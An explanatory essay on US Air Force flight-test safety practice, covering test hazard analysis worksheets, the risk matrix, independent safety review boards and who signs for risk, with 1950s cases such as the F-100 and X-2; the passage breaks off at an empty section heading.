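# Hazard analysis, safety review boards and go/no-go authority in flight testing, and what an AI counterpart would need

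## What flight test approval is and how it arose from the losses of the 1950s

Flight testing means flying a new or modified aircraft to find out how it behaves before anyone has to rely on it. Designers predict this behaviour using calculations, wind tunnels and simulators, and the flights test those predictions. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which pilots have already flown it and found it controllable. Much of flight testing is envelope expansion, which means widening that range step by step. Because nobody has flown the aircraft outside its envelope, test organisations require approval before a team does so. At American government test centers today, reviewers from outside the project examine the hazards, an official accepts the remaining risk, and people in the control room or in the air can call the flight off.

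The basic unit of flight testing is the test point, one planned condition and manoeuvre at which the team takes data, such as a steady turn at a set speed and height. Teams fly the points in a required order, called the build-up, from known and mild to unknown and severe. For example, engineers on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew between 1959 and 1968, raised its top speed by half a Mach number per flight, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. They were following the habit of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958, according to *The X-15 Project*, a chapter on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. Smaller steps leave less room for surprise between one point and the next, but they require more flights.

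The Air Force Test Center (2022) requires its teams to define the build-up clearly and to consider smaller steps where they have no prediction they can trust. It also wants them to document their criteria for continuing and, more importantly in its view, for stopping. That emphasis seems right, because people with an aircraft in the air and a schedule to keep are badly placed to set a limit on the spot. The crew flies from test cards, which list the day's test points. According to the Center, engineers write margins of time, airspeed and g (acceleration as a multiple of gravity) into the cards, and the crew manages whatever else comes up.

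### Three decisions

At Air Force centers, a technical review board judges whether the test plan is technically sound, meaning that the method will produce the data the team wants. A safety review board separately considers whether the risk is acceptable. By then the test team has listed the hazards on worksheets, with their causes and controls, and proposed a risk level, which the board can confirm or change. A commander or director, called the test execution authority, signs to accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the controls. Edwards Air Force Base requires both an approved test plan and an approved safety plan for a test. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), written for the wing that tests aircraft at Edwards, describes the two plans together as a contract between the test team and the official who approves them.

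The remaining decision is whether to go ahead with each test point on the card when the crew reaches it. A test director supervises the control room. A test conductor talks to the crew and clears each point if the go/no-go criteria, conditions the team wrote down in advance, are met. This decision can't be made in a meeting weeks earlier because it depends on what the instruments show on the morning of the flight.

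It also depends on people speaking up. A training film that Edwards made around 1992, later replayed at a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop, shows an F-16 flying a series of test points with its nose pitched well above its direction of travel. A propulsion engineer in the control room sees the engine's burner pressure become less steady with every point. He wonders how the test director would take an interruption, and keeps quiet. The conductor, unaware of this, clears the next point. The flight was staged, but both boards could have passed its plan without comment.

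### Independence and stopping power

After any test accident, it is worth asking whether the people who judged the test were independent of it and whether anyone could have stopped it. The same questions are worth asking in any other industry that tests dangerous systems, including AI development.

The Air Force has a written definition of independence. In Demsher's handbook, an independent reviewer is someone who has no vested interest in the success of the test and was not directly responsible for developing the test package. A vested interest is a stake from which the reviewer can expect a direct effect on his or her finances, professional standing or reputation. Demsher advises against using reviewers from the prime contractor because their parent company has a financial stake in the result. The Air Force Test Center's policy sets stricter requirements for the chair of the safety review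 board, who must be a government employee, be outside the control or influence of the organisation running the test, and have direct access to the commander.

The definition allows for degrees of independence. Reviewers should come from outside the test unit, but they may come from inside it. Helping with the safety plan or taking part in the flights does not by itself disqualify them. It is therefore more useful to ask what a reviewer stood to lose than whether they belonged to a separate unit on the organisation chart.

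Independent reviewers at Edwards mostly lack stopping power, the ability to prevent or halt a test without the agreement of those who want it to continue. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*, the board only advises, and the official who accepts the risk makes the decision. That official sits in the chain of command of the organisation that carries out the test, as Demsher sets out. The veto therefore belongs to someone whose command is supposed to get tests done, rather than to the most independent people in the process. A decent argument for this arrangement is that a commander who must sign for a risk has good reason to listen to the board, but how well it works depends on how well the commander listens.

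### What the loss figures support

The usual story has this system growing out of the carnage of the 1950s, and it often comes with a number: test pilots died at a rate of about one a week. The number moves around. In Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Airforce* (2010) the weekly deaths belong to the years of the two World Wars, and by 2010 the rate has fallen to one death every two or three years. (Rates built on such small numbers jump about. A single B-52 crashed on a test mission at Edwards on 15 June 2026 and killed eight people, as Cloys, in *Air Force honors B-52 crew during memorial service at Edwards AFB*, reports.)

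The Air Force Flight Test Center's official history, *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), counts at least 13 deaths at the base in 1948, a year it singles out as particularly tragic, but warns that the surviving records are very incomplete. One death a week would make 52 a year, four times that count. The figure is for deaths, not accidents or pilots killed. One crash that June, of the YB-49 flying-wing bomber, killed all five men aboard, including Captain Glen Edwards, after whom the Air Force renamed the base in 1949.

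A weekly rate might still be right for the whole country, counting the manufacturers' own airfields, the Navy and the Army's old test centre at Wright Field in Ohio, but nobody seems to have documented it. There seems to be no official total for the 1950s, either for Edwards or for the manufacturers. Individual deaths are better documented. According to Doidge's *A Eulogy for Edwards AFB*, one school at Edwards is named after Captain William Bailey, who died in a B-50 crash in 1951.

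Two enthusiasts, Peter Merlin and Tony Moore, have compiled a list of more than 600 crash locations in the Mojave Desert. That figure can't be used as a count of deaths in testing. Richard Hallion, a former Air Force historian, told the Los Angeles Times that the records often gave only a rough idea of where an aircraft had come down (*Pair of 'geeks' sifts through history for aviation ruins*, 2013).

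Research flights are much better documented. NASA's *On the Frontier* (2023) lists them by aircraft type, from the X-1 of 1946 to the lifting bodies of the 1970s. NASA counts about 15 major accidents and four deaths in piloted X-planes since 1946, with three of the deaths in the X-2 programme and one in the X-15. That death count is too low by at least one, since Major Raymond Popson died in October 1953 when his X-5 failed to recover from a spin. NASA also commemorates three pilots, including Howard Lilly, who died flying NACA or NASA aircraft in the whole history of its Edwards center. These small numbers cover the flights that engineers prepared most methodically. Most testing at the base consisted of hurried evaluations of aircraft that the Air Force wanted to buy, and most of the deaths probably occurred in those evaluations, for which the counts are least reliable.

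Not every loss happened at a dangerous test point. The X-1A exploded in August 1955 while attached to its carrier aircraft, because a leather gasket reacted with liquid oxygen; the pilot escaped. Captain Iven Kincheloe died in July 1958 after his F-104's engine failed on takeoff and his ejection went wrong. The 412th Test Wing's *This week in Edwards history* (2017) records both accidents. A board reviewing a list of manoeuvres might have missed both problems, but someone examining the design for hazards might have caught the gasket.

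### Who approved a flight in the 1950s

In the early 1950s, the organisation flying a test aircraft mostly decided for itself whether a flight should go ahead. Edwards Air Force Base's *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School History* records that in 1934 the Army stopped developing its own aircraft and cut its testing largely to checking the performance of what private manufacturers delivered. Manufacturers were responsible for the first flights of a new type, which involved the most unknowns. By 1951 the Air Force divided testing into eight phases. The contractor showed in Phase I that the prototype was airworthy, Air Force pilots checked it briefly against the contract in Phase II, the contractor refined it and proved its structure in Phase III, and the Air Force evaluated early production aircraft at length in Phase IV. Later phases covered weather, operational use and training. The scheme did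 not include a standing board of outsiders to examine hazards before a flight.

Authority rested with individuals. Major General Albert Boyd, who commanded the Edwards center for part of the period, flew and approved every type that the Air Force acquired between 1947 and 1957. Scott Crossfield, a NACA pilot who arrived in 1950, called the place "an Indianapolis without rules". *Breaking the Mishap Chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) calls the image of the pilots as reckless cowboys misleading and describes them as highly trained, educated professionals. The book also says that people in aviation's early years often blamed "pilot error" unfairly. This matters for approval because people who blame the pilot have less reason to ask who let the flight go ahead.

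The F-100 fighter is the clearest case of independent testers lacking the authority to stop production. After Phase I, North American, its manufacturer, reported that the aircraft was essentially ready for production. Lieutenant Colonel Pete Everest, the center's chief of flight test operations, flew Phase II and disagreed. He found serious stability and control problems at high speed and recommended substantial modification and a fresh evaluation before production. North American then got the Air Force to bring in pilots from operational units, who loved the aircraft but were not trained to find the kind of fault Everest had found. Tactical Air Command wanted the fighter, and acquisition officials ordered it.

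By late 1954 F-100As were entering service, and within a short time four went out of control and broke up, killing two pilots. The cause was inertia coupling, in which a fast manoeuvre can set off violent swings in pitch and yaw in an aircraft with most of its weight along the fuselage. More than 70 aircraft had already left the production line, and all needed modification. *Ad Inexplorata*, the test center's own history, predictably concludes that early and independent Air Force testing is worthwhile. Even without that conclusion, the events show a serious weakness in the arrangement. Everest had his own Phase II and the right to report what he found, but he could not hold up production.

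The loss of the X-2 rocket plane is harder to interpret. In July 1956 Everest took it to Mach 2.87 and reported that the controls were only marginally effective at high speed. Wind tunnel tests, simulator work and data from his flights pointed to very severe stability problems near Mach 3. On 27 September Captain Mel Apt reached Mach 3.2, lost control through inertia coupling, and died. He had gone about a third of a Mach number faster than Everest, a modest step by the NACA's half-Mach habit. But Everest had flown the build-up in speed, and this was Apt's first flight in the aircraft. The review board described in ETHW's *At the High Speed Flight Station* met after the crash, with the wreck set up on stands in a hangar.

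### From missiles to review boards

NACA and NASA engineers began scrutinising flights in advance as part of planning them. Before each X-15 flight, a planning engineer asked specialists in stability, structures and heating what they needed, then worked out the sequence of manoeuvres. The planners were senior engineers with years of experience on earlier research aircraft. This expert scrutiny came from inside the programme. Present-day NASA policy explicitly includes an outside element, requiring the director of any center that operates aircraft to maintain a flight operations office independent of the programmes.

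The Air Force's formal requirements had a different origin. Aviation had long relied on what engineers called fly-fix-fly, which meant building an aircraft on the best knowledge available, flying it until something went wrong, correcting the problem and flying again. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, nuclear weapons and space travel made this approach unacceptable because even a first accident could do too much harm. The alternative was system safety, the search for hazards in a design before it operates. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) distinguishes it from both industrial safety and reliability engineering. The idea may date from the 1940s, according to *History of System Safety* (2018), but obligations on contractors came later.

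McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* begins the sequence with a 1962 document on ballistic missiles from the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division. In 1963 the Air Force issued a general specification, MIL-S-38130, and a revision of June 1966 covered aircraft, space and electronics. The revision came too soon to be a response to the collision of an XB-70 bomber and its F-104 escort that same month, because a specification takes longer than that to write. The first military standard for the whole Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882, followed on 15 July 1969, according to the cover of its successor, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). The catalogue entry for NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969) states that the purpose of MIL-STD-882 was to give uniform requirements for setting up and running system safety programmes.

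The 1969 standard was less complete than its reputation suggests. McAllister and Turner note that it defined levels of hazard but had no matrix for combining severity with probability. The June 1977 revision added hazard probabilities and the acceptance of risk. Flight test approval today centres on an official accepting a stated residual risk, a step that entered the standard some twenty years after Apt's death.

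None of these documents set up a review board at a test center. Their connection to Edwards is the system safety method, whose principles the Air Force Test Center's current policy applies to the planning and conduct of every test that uses its people, aircraft or ranges. It is unclear when Edwards first convened a safety review board. The Flight Test Safety Committee's account of the process is undated, and the name it uses for the center, Air Force Flight Test Center, was current from 1951 to 2012.

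The best evidence that the losses of the 1950s caused the reform is the F-100, which became a textbook case for people who wanted the Air Force more deeply involved in testing new aircraft. In 1958 the Air Force replaced the eight phases with three categories and planned to take management control earlier. But the center's own history attributes this to the growing complexity of the aircraft, fragmented testing and expensive retrofits. The change affected who tested what and created no independent review of hazards. The men who later wrote the review rules had surely heard stories about the X-2 and the F-100, which probably had some influence on them. Still, the earliest documents that can be dated concern ballistic missiles.

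## How a test hazard analysis is written and how a test gets its risk level

Air Force testers call the hazard worksheet a test hazard analysis. The team fills in one per hazard and bases its proposed risk level for the whole test on the ratings in these worksheets. The level determines how senior an official must accept the risk, so a mistake in it can send the decision to the wrong official. The rules come from an instruction that the Air Force Test Center issued in November 2022, which Demsher still listed as current in February 2025.

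At Edwards, the main author is the project safety lead, typically a member of the test team, who works with a unit safety officer and the project's pilot or other operator. The 412th Test Wing (2023) requires them to review lessons from similar tests or record that they found none. Engineers can also have the Test Center's AI Flight Test Assistant write first drafts of their test documents, but they must still review and finish those drafts. More than 800 people in the Department of the Air Force were trying out the assistant by April 2026, according to Cloys in *From weeks to minutes*.

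### Which hazards get a worksheet

A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as loss of control, and a mishap is the unplanned event in which the harm happens, such as the crash that may follow. Worksheets cover only "test unique" hazards, which come from the test itself and not from the normal operation of the aircraft. The Air Force Test Center gives sunburn among people working outside as an example of a hazard that usually doesn't count. Bird strikes usually don't count either, unless the test makes one more likely than usual, as repeated low passes over a lake might. All the hazards of a new aircraft's first tests count, because nobody has yet established what its normal operation is.

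This keeps the safety plan short enough to read, but it relies on the team's idea of what is normal. A team testing a new radar could well leave an engine failure on takeoff, like Iven Kincheloe's, off its worksheets.

The team writes precautions that apply to the whole test as general minimizing procedures. These cover, for example, the order of the build-up, the weather, the go/no-go criteria and the measurements that the control room must watch. Demsher recommends a worksheet for a hazard with several causes or many steps, and a general procedure for a simple hazard or for a precaution that would otherwise appear on several worksheets.

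Under the handbook's rules, each procedure should state who does what and when, using the verb "shall", and phrases such as "if able" are not allowed. In one of its bad examples, a weapons switch "will be checked" before someone turns on the battery. In the corrected version, the aircraft commander shall verify that the switch is off. Naming a person matters because if everyone in a control room assumes that someone else is watching a gauge, no one watches it.

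### Before and after the hazard

The worksheet starts with the hazard's possible causes, such as a design fault, a broken part, bad software, the weather or an operator's mistake. (The hazard analysis for SpaceShipTwo left out the pilot error that led to the spaceplane's breakup in 2014.) The effect is what happens if nobody controls the hazard, usually some degree of injury or damage.

The team can intervene at two points between the causes and the effect. Controls, such as checking the fuel balance before a manoeuvre, make it less likely that a cause will lead to the hazard. Corrective actions, such as recovering from a spin, are taken once the hazard has occurred to prevent a mishap. The last field is for optional comments, which can support the rating but can't be used to impose requirements.

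The Air Force Test Center sets an order of preference among precautions:

1. Design the hazard out, by redesigning the system or the test, or by not doing the test.
2. Change the test method, for example with a more gradual build-up.
3. Add safety devices, such as a spin chute, a parachute that helps stop a spin.
4. Add warning devices, or instruments that someone actively monitors.
5. Write procedures and train people to follow them.

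The options near the top seem to rank higher because they depend less on somebody doing the right thing at a bad moment. Procedures are also the easiest precaution to add late in a project, so reviewers have reason to be suspicious of a worksheet that contains little else.

### An illustrative worksheet

For example, a team might want to fly a new fighter at a high angle of attack, with the nose pointing well above the direction of travel. The air may stop flowing smoothly over the wings and tail, and the controls can become much less effective. The hazard is loss of control, and the effect is the loss of the aircraft and its pilot. The entries and figures below are invented, but they follow the Center's fields.

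| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is less stable than the engineers predicted | The test conductor shall raise the angle by no more than 2 degrees per test point, and shall clear the next point only after the stability engineer has compared the last one with the prediction |
| One wing holds more fuel than the other | The pilot shall check the fuel balance before each point |
| A faulty sensor sends the flight computer the wrong angle | The controls engineer shall compare two independent sensors during each point, and shall call a stop if they differ by more than 1 degree |
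| The pilot pulls past the planned angle | The pilot shall fly the day's points in the simulator no more than three days before the flight |

If the aircraft goes out of control anyway, the pilot shall begin the corrective actions by centring the controls. If the aircraft is still spinning at 25,000 feet, the pilot shall deploy the spin chute, and if it is still out of control at 10,000 feet, the pilot shall eject.

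The team would also set a minimum starting height, perhaps 35,000 feet, as a general minimizing procedure. Starting high gives the corrective actions time to work, though it doesn't prevent a loss of control. Similarly, the team has to fit the spin chute before the flight, but it helps only after something has gone wrong. A reviewer therefore has to read the worksheet as a whole, because a recovery procedure that needs 15,000 feet won't work on a test card that starts at 12,000.

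### The two scales and the matrix

The team rates each hazard by the severity of the mishap it could lead to and by the probability of that mishap. The Air Force Test Center defines four levels of severity:

| Severity | People and equipment | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or loss of an aircraft, facility or expensive system | $2.5 million or more |
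| Critical | Permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or severe damage | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs working days, or minor damage | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| Negligible | Superficial injury or incidental damage | Under $60,000 |

The descriptions take priority over the dollar figures, which include only direct costs. Demsher points out that a hazard is not Catastrophic if it only ends a $5 million mission early.

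Probability runs from level A to level E. It refers to the whole period for which the official accepts the risk, which may include many flights. Each combination of severity and probability has a risk level:

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: above 10% | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| B: 1% to 10% | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
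| C: 0.1% to 1% | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE |
| D: 0.0001% to 0.1% | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |
| E: below 0.0001% | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |

HIGH means a significant risk remains after all precautions, MEDIUM means a greater risk than normal, and LOW means little or no more risk than in normal operations. The scale has no "unacceptable" level, and no level automatically rules out a test, but reviewers can recommend against one.

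Suppose that without precautions the fighter has a 10% chance of going out of control at some point in the programme, and that half of such episodes end in a crash. The chance of a crash is then 5%, which is probability level B and makes the risk HIGH. If the controls cut the chance of losing control to 1%, and the corrective actions save the aircraft 19 times out of 20, the chance of a crash falls to 0.05%, which is probability level D and makes the risk MEDIUM. The severity remains Catastrophic even if the pilot always ejects safely, because losing the aircraft is enough for that rating.

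A hazard can have more than one credible outcome. Perhaps half the episodes would overstrain the airframe and cost $1 million to repair. That is a 0.5% chance of a Critical mishap, which is also a MEDIUM risk. Under the rule Demsher gives, the team enters the highest risk level among the outcomes on the worksheet. Here the levels tie, so the team records the probability of the more severe outcome, the crash, and mentions the airframe damage in the comments.

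This rating is less firm than it looks, because nobody has data on how often an aircraft goes out of control at angles it has never flown. The Air Force Test Center reminds reviewers that their ratings are subjective, and Demsher advises them to work mainly from the verbal descriptions because test programmes can rarely compute meaningful probabilities. But using the descriptions might lead to a different rating. Level D is for a mishap that is "highly unlikely", and the Center's example is a test that approaches the design limits and that people have done before without problems. A first high angle of attack test of a new fighter hardly fits that description. A reviewer who thinks a crash is only "unlikely", and would be surprised by one, should choose level C, which makes the test HIGH and can change who signs for it.

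### Adding up the hazards

Most demanding tests have several worksheets. Suppose a test has ten independent hazards, each with a 0.05% chance of causing a fatal loss. Each hazard is MEDIUM by itself, but the chance that at least one causes a fatal loss is about 0.5% (1 − 0.9995^10). A single hazard with that probability would be level C and HIGH. Three of these hazards, with a combined chance of about 0.15%, would be enough to reach that level.

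The Air Force Test Center warns reviewers that the cumulative risk of a test often exceeds the individual risks, and it forbids them to set the overall level below that of the worst hazard. It gives them no formula for the total, and they are supposed to weigh the complexity of the test, their own experience and the possibility of "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has imagined.

A formula based on the letters would not help much, because level D covers three orders of magnitude, from one in a million to one in a thousand. Ten level D hazards could add up to between 0.001% and 1%. Hazards that share a cause give a somewhat lower total than independent ones, because they tend to occur together and the aircraft can be lost only once. But any mistake the engineers made about that cause affects all the estimates.

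The total risk can also be missed when a team divides up its work. The Center encourages teams to consider splitting a large, complex plan into smaller safety plans for successive phases. This is sensible, since reviewers probably assess 30 pages better than 300, but each plan then covers a shorter period and a smaller share of the risk. A programme with a 0.5% chance of a fatal loss could be approved as ten plans with a 0.05% chance each, all rated MEDIUM. An official who approves them one at a time may never see the total, even if nobody is trying to hide it.

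### Can the matrix put risks in the wrong order?

The matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, even by a measure that the Air Force Test Center uses itself. To decide which boxes to call NEGLIGIBLE, the Center multiplied the cost of a mishap by its probability and set a ceiling of $600, the figure for a $60,000 mishap with a 1% chance. By the same calculation, a Marginal mishap that costs $500,000 and has a 50% chance of happening has an expected cost of $250,000, and it falls in a MEDIUM box. A Critical mishap that costs $700,000 and has a 2% chance falls in a HIGH box, although its expected cost is $14,000, about one-eighteenth as much.

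The Center uses this measure only for the bottom category, though, and dollar figures leave out injuries. Giving extra weight to severe mishaps is also defensible, although a $700,000 loss is not much more severe than a $500,000 one. Each box also covers a range of severities and probabilities. A crash that kills one person and a crash that kills eight are both Catastrophic. And as the Center acknowledges, precautions that cut the chance of a mishap from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 can leave its rating unchanged.

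Risk researchers have criticised such matrices for years, and Louis Anthony Cox published a well-known critique in 2008. Some testers have reached a similar view through experience. In *The Evolution of Risk Mitigation in Flight Test for Complex Systems*, Canclini describes using a matrix to plan F-16 demonstration flights for the Indian Air Force in 2010. The flights then produced a series of unexpected events. When he looked into what he could have done better, he found many researchers urging people to use the matrix cautiously and to explain the unstated judgements it relies on.

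A coarse scale may be good enough if people use the matrix only to decide how senior the approving official should be, and that official then reads the worksheets. People need the estimates behind the ratings to compare hazards or decide which one most deserves another month of work.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A more basic problem is that the team can only write a worksheet for a hazard somebody has thought of. Douglas Wickert, an Air Force colonel, addressed this in *Risk Awareness and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* after commanding a group of 13 flight test squadrons that lost two aircraft in two years, with one death. He argues that testers who use a risk matrix treat their problems like roulette, where a player doesn't know where the ball will land but can calculate the odds. In his view, testers mostly lack knowledge of the aircraft, which is why they need the test.

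His alternative is "risk awareness", noticing what is uncertain and what could follow from it. He models it on situational awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is going on around the aircraft, and thinks crews can develop it through experience, briefings and debriefings. His evidence is thin so far. He sorted the 18 flight test accidents he could get reports for, from a period of about seven and a half years, into random failures, operational or compliance problems, and uncertainty. He conjectured that uncertainty accounts for most flight test accidents, but described this as a question for further research. Hindsight is also a problem, because one can find something the crew didn't know in almost any accident.

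Canclini summarises the practical side of the framework from a paper that Wickert gave in 2018. Wickert dismissed probability estimates in flight testing as "little more than wild guesses" and preferred rules of thumb, such as treating surprises as warnings. Suppose the fighter in the example yaws twice as much as predicted at one test point but stays within every limit. A team that looks only at its worksheets might carry on, because none of the listed hazards has occurred, but a team that follows Wickert's rule would stop and find out why the prediction was wrong. This rule seems to me the most useful part of the proposal, and following it causes little more than some delay.

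The existing system does make some allowance for the unexpected. If results are worse than predicted in a way that affects the safety of continuing, the Air Force Test Center treats this as an unexpected test event and puts the associated test points on hold. Its reviewers must also allow for unknown unknowns when they set the overall risk level, but they have no method for doing so.

In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2020), Canclini discusses Wickert's ideas with Ben Luther, a fellow tester, and reports that some colleagues were sceptical or found the paper overwhelming. Luther likes Wickert's view that the present tools are incomplete rather than wrong, and thinks people overuse the matrix on problems that don't suit it. Canclini suggests that teams begin by sorting hazards according to whether they can know the odds, and invite contrarians to their planning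 sessions. He also cautions that watching for surprises has limits, because some accidents come without warning. He mentions a more conservative reply, which is to leave the tools alone, use them better, and give overworked test teams some relief. That reply has some merit, since a tired team is unlikely to do a more elaborate analysis well.

A different remedy is to search for hazards more systematically. Nancy Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from a map of who or what controls each part of a system. Analysts look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen, including when every component works as designed. They can begin while the aircraft is still a concept. Wickert came to see STPA as a powerful way for a team starting from scratch to find hazards, but he and Leveson disagree about its limits. The method relies on a model of how the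 aircraft behaves, and Wickert thinks that model comes from the flights themselves. Cost is another obstacle. Canclini found supporters for the method at Lockheed Martin in 2020 but could not get the company to integrate and fund it.

In practice, testers seem to use a mixture of methods. *Uncovering the Test Pilots' Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws on interviews, observation and a survey of 49 flight test practitioners, with a further 21 to validate the results. The teams used probabilities when events were repeatable enough to support them, and otherwise relied on precautionary controls and experienced people's rules of thumb. Many practitioners said their organisations required probability ratings, which they treated with caution or ignored when the ratings clearly didn't fit. The sample is small, and people may describe their own habits too favourably. But if Air Force testers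 do the same, the rating that decides who must sign for a test is based partly on probabilities they don't always believe.

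## Who reviews and who decides at the US Air Force Test Center

The imaginary fighter from the last section now has a test plan, a set of hazard worksheets and a proposed risk level of MEDIUM. At Edwards these papers form a test package, which must pass a technical review and a safety review and then be approved before the team can fly. In Demsher's ideal schedule, the team requests its safety review 40 days before the first test, though the timing varies greatly with the test's size and risk.

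### The technical review

Technical reviewers judge whether the test will produce useful data. For their review, Edwards Air Force Base's *412 TW Test Plans* (2016) requires a plan to cover the objectives, the test points and techniques, the instruments needed, and how engineers will analyse the data. A reviewer might ask whether the fighter's sensors record fast enough to catch a sudden yaw.

The test unit's chief engineer sends the plan to the wing's technical director, who either keeps the review or delegates it to an engineering group or squadron. A full board is the normal method, especially for envelope expansion, and the technical director must agree to any other method. The board needs at least one independent engineer and, for nearly all flight tests, an independent pilot or other operator. The project's own engineers and pilots attend as consultants.

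Whoever ran the review then writes a memorandum rating the plan as adequate to meet its objectives, adequate after certain changes, or inadequate. The team can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why. The explanation goes into the test package, and the technical director is told of the rejection.

A package rated "inadequate" may still go on to safety review. The team needs a signed memorandum first, but the rules don't seem to require a favourable one. Demsher also describes the safety board's advice as particularly important for tests that are not technically adequate, which suggests that some of these tests reach the board.

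### The safety review

The safety board focuses on what could go wrong when the team flies the plan. The 412th Test Wing tells board members not to question the plan's technical adequacy. This keeps safety meetings from becoming arguments about data, but technical and safety questions overlap. For example, whether engineers can trust a wind tunnel prediction is a technical question, but the answer largely determines how dangerous the fighter's next test point is. The Air Force Test Center reduces the problem by asking for the same reviewers on both boards wherever possible.

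The smallest board normally has a chair, a technical expert and an operations reviewer with experience of similar tests. The fighter's board would probably also need specialists in flight controls, engines and structures. Board members get the papers at least three working days ahead unless the chair agrees to less. At the meeting, they go through the worksheets with the team, suggest changes and discuss the remaining risk. The chair then polls them on each hazard and on the test as a whole. If they can't agree, the chair sets the risk level and records the disagreement.

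According to Demsher, the board determines a test's overall risk level. If the flight controls specialist persuades the other members that a crash is likelier than the team wrote, and the board raises the test from MEDIUM to HIGH, neither the team nor the official who will approve the test can overrule it. This is probably the board's most important power, since the level determines who must sign.

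The board has much less control over the plan itself, because its members can't force anything into the package. If they want the fighter to advance in steps of 1 degree and the team prefers 2, the team's version can go forward. But the chair can turn a serious safety issue into an action item, which the team must answer and only the chair can close. An open item may raise the risk assessment or hold up approval of some test points. A determined chair could therefore delay a test for a while, and the team might well accept the smaller steps to stay on schedule.

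The board recommends either that the test go ahead or that some or all of it not go ahead. If it advises against an elevated-risk test (one rated MEDIUM or HIGH), the chair must explain why in a written summary for the test execution authority. That official decides whether the risk is tolerable and can approve the test against the board's advice.

### When one meeting does both jobs

For simpler or lower-risk tests, the team can ask for a combined board, which does the technical review and then the safety review. The head of the technical review and the safety chair must both agree to this. A combined board takes less of the reviewers' time, and they reach the safety questions with the details of the test fresh in their minds. Demsher recommends a break between the two halves, such as lunch, and considers a combined board generally inappropriate if the work would take more than one working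 day.

The main loss from combining the boards is the time between meetings. Separate boards let the team correct its plan after the technical review and then work out the hazards of the corrected version. If the boards are combined, technical reviewers might reorder the fighter's test points in the morning, and safety reviewers would have to judge the new order that afternoon from worksheets written for the old one. People who have spent the morning improving a test may also find it harder to recommend against it.

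Student projects at the Air Force's Test Pilot School normally go through a combined board whatever their proposed risk level, presumably because the course has a fixed timetable.

One independent test safety officer and at least one other reviewer can replace the full board if they all rate the risk NEGLIGIBLE, the lowest level. Teams can't use this shortcut for envelope expansion if the wing is accepting the risk to the aircraft.

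### Who counts as independent

Safety reviewers at the Air Force Test Center can't have a vested interest, meaning a direct stake in finances, professional standing or reputation. They also can't be the project's own engineers or pilots, have had more than limited involvement in preparing the plans, or be the official who will approve the test. The Center prefers reviewers from outside the test unit, most strongly when the team proposes MEDIUM or HIGH risk.

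The test team may nominate its own reviewers, but the chair approves the list and can add to it. If a board that includes people from the test unit rates the risk higher than the team did, the chair must consider whether a different set of reviewers should review the test again.

The chair of the safety review board must be a government employee from outside the organisation running the test, and must either work full-time in safety or have formal approval from the wing's chief of safety. The wing's test safety office chooses the chair, and the test team can only propose a name from an approved list. The chair has direct access to the commander. Without it, a squadron in a hurry could filter what the commander hears.

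This independence is limited, though, because the test safety office is part of the wing. A chair from that office doesn't answer to the squadron flying the fighter, but the office and the squadron have the same wing commander, who may decide whether a HIGH risk test goes ahead.

### Who signs

The Air Force Test Center assigns approval according to the risk level that the board has set:

| Risk level | Who approves | Who else must hear of it |
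|---|---|---|
| LOW, including NEGLIGIBLE | Squadron commander or equivalent | Group commander, except for NEGLIGIBLE tests |
| MEDIUM | Group commander or equivalent | Wing commander |
| HIGH | Center commander, who may delegate to the wing commander | Headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command, the Center's parent command |

Major General Scott Cain, then the Center's commander, delegated HIGH risk approvals to the wing commanders in a memorandum of 9 August 2024. Demsher reports that Cain barred them from passing this authority to their deputies. The delegation moves the decision closer to the test but also removes a check. A package that goes to the Center commander for a decision first passes through the Center's chief of safety for coordination, but when a wing commander decides, the chief of safety and the Center commander only receive notice.

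Several smaller rules stop people from seeking out whoever is most willing to sign. A commander may pass a decision up to the next level, but doing so doesn't change the risk rating. Deputies can sign for LOW and MEDIUM tests only when the commander is unavailable and has delegated the authority. If a squadron's director of operations is authorized to sign for a test but is also its project pilot, someone else must sign. A new commander immediately becomes responsible for the risks that predecessors accepted and must be told about them.

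The Air Force Test Center also forbids "approval by negation", in which a test goes ahead because the official hasn't objected. An official who hasn't objected may not have read the package. The aircraft therefore stays on the ground until the official actively approves the test, normally with a signature.

The official should also not attend the safety board. The Center is concerned that a commander in the room could influence the risk assessment or undermine the chair. A major who thinks the fighter's test is HIGH risk may find that harder to argue in front of a colonel who wants it flown next month. In extraordinary circumstances the official can attend to understand a complex problem quickly, but can't take part or vote.

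Instead, the official may ask for a separate approval briefing, which should cover any disagreement between the board and the team. For MEDIUM risk tests at Edwards, the group commander requires the board's chair or a representative to attend, along with the aircrew and engineers. A team member takes minutes, and the commander won't sign until a summary of the meeting is complete.

When the aircraft belongs to its manufacturer and the Air Force unit only supports the test, the Air Force official who signs normally accepts only the risk to Air Force people and equipment and to the public. The manufacturer carries the risk to its own aircraft. Demsher suggests that a board for envelope expansion under this arrangement would typically consist of a chair, an operations reviewer and a range safety specialist, and wouldn't necessarily need the engineers who usually review such flights. A statement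 that an Air Force board reviewed the test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the board assessed most of the risk to the pilot.

### What a reviewer can do with an objection

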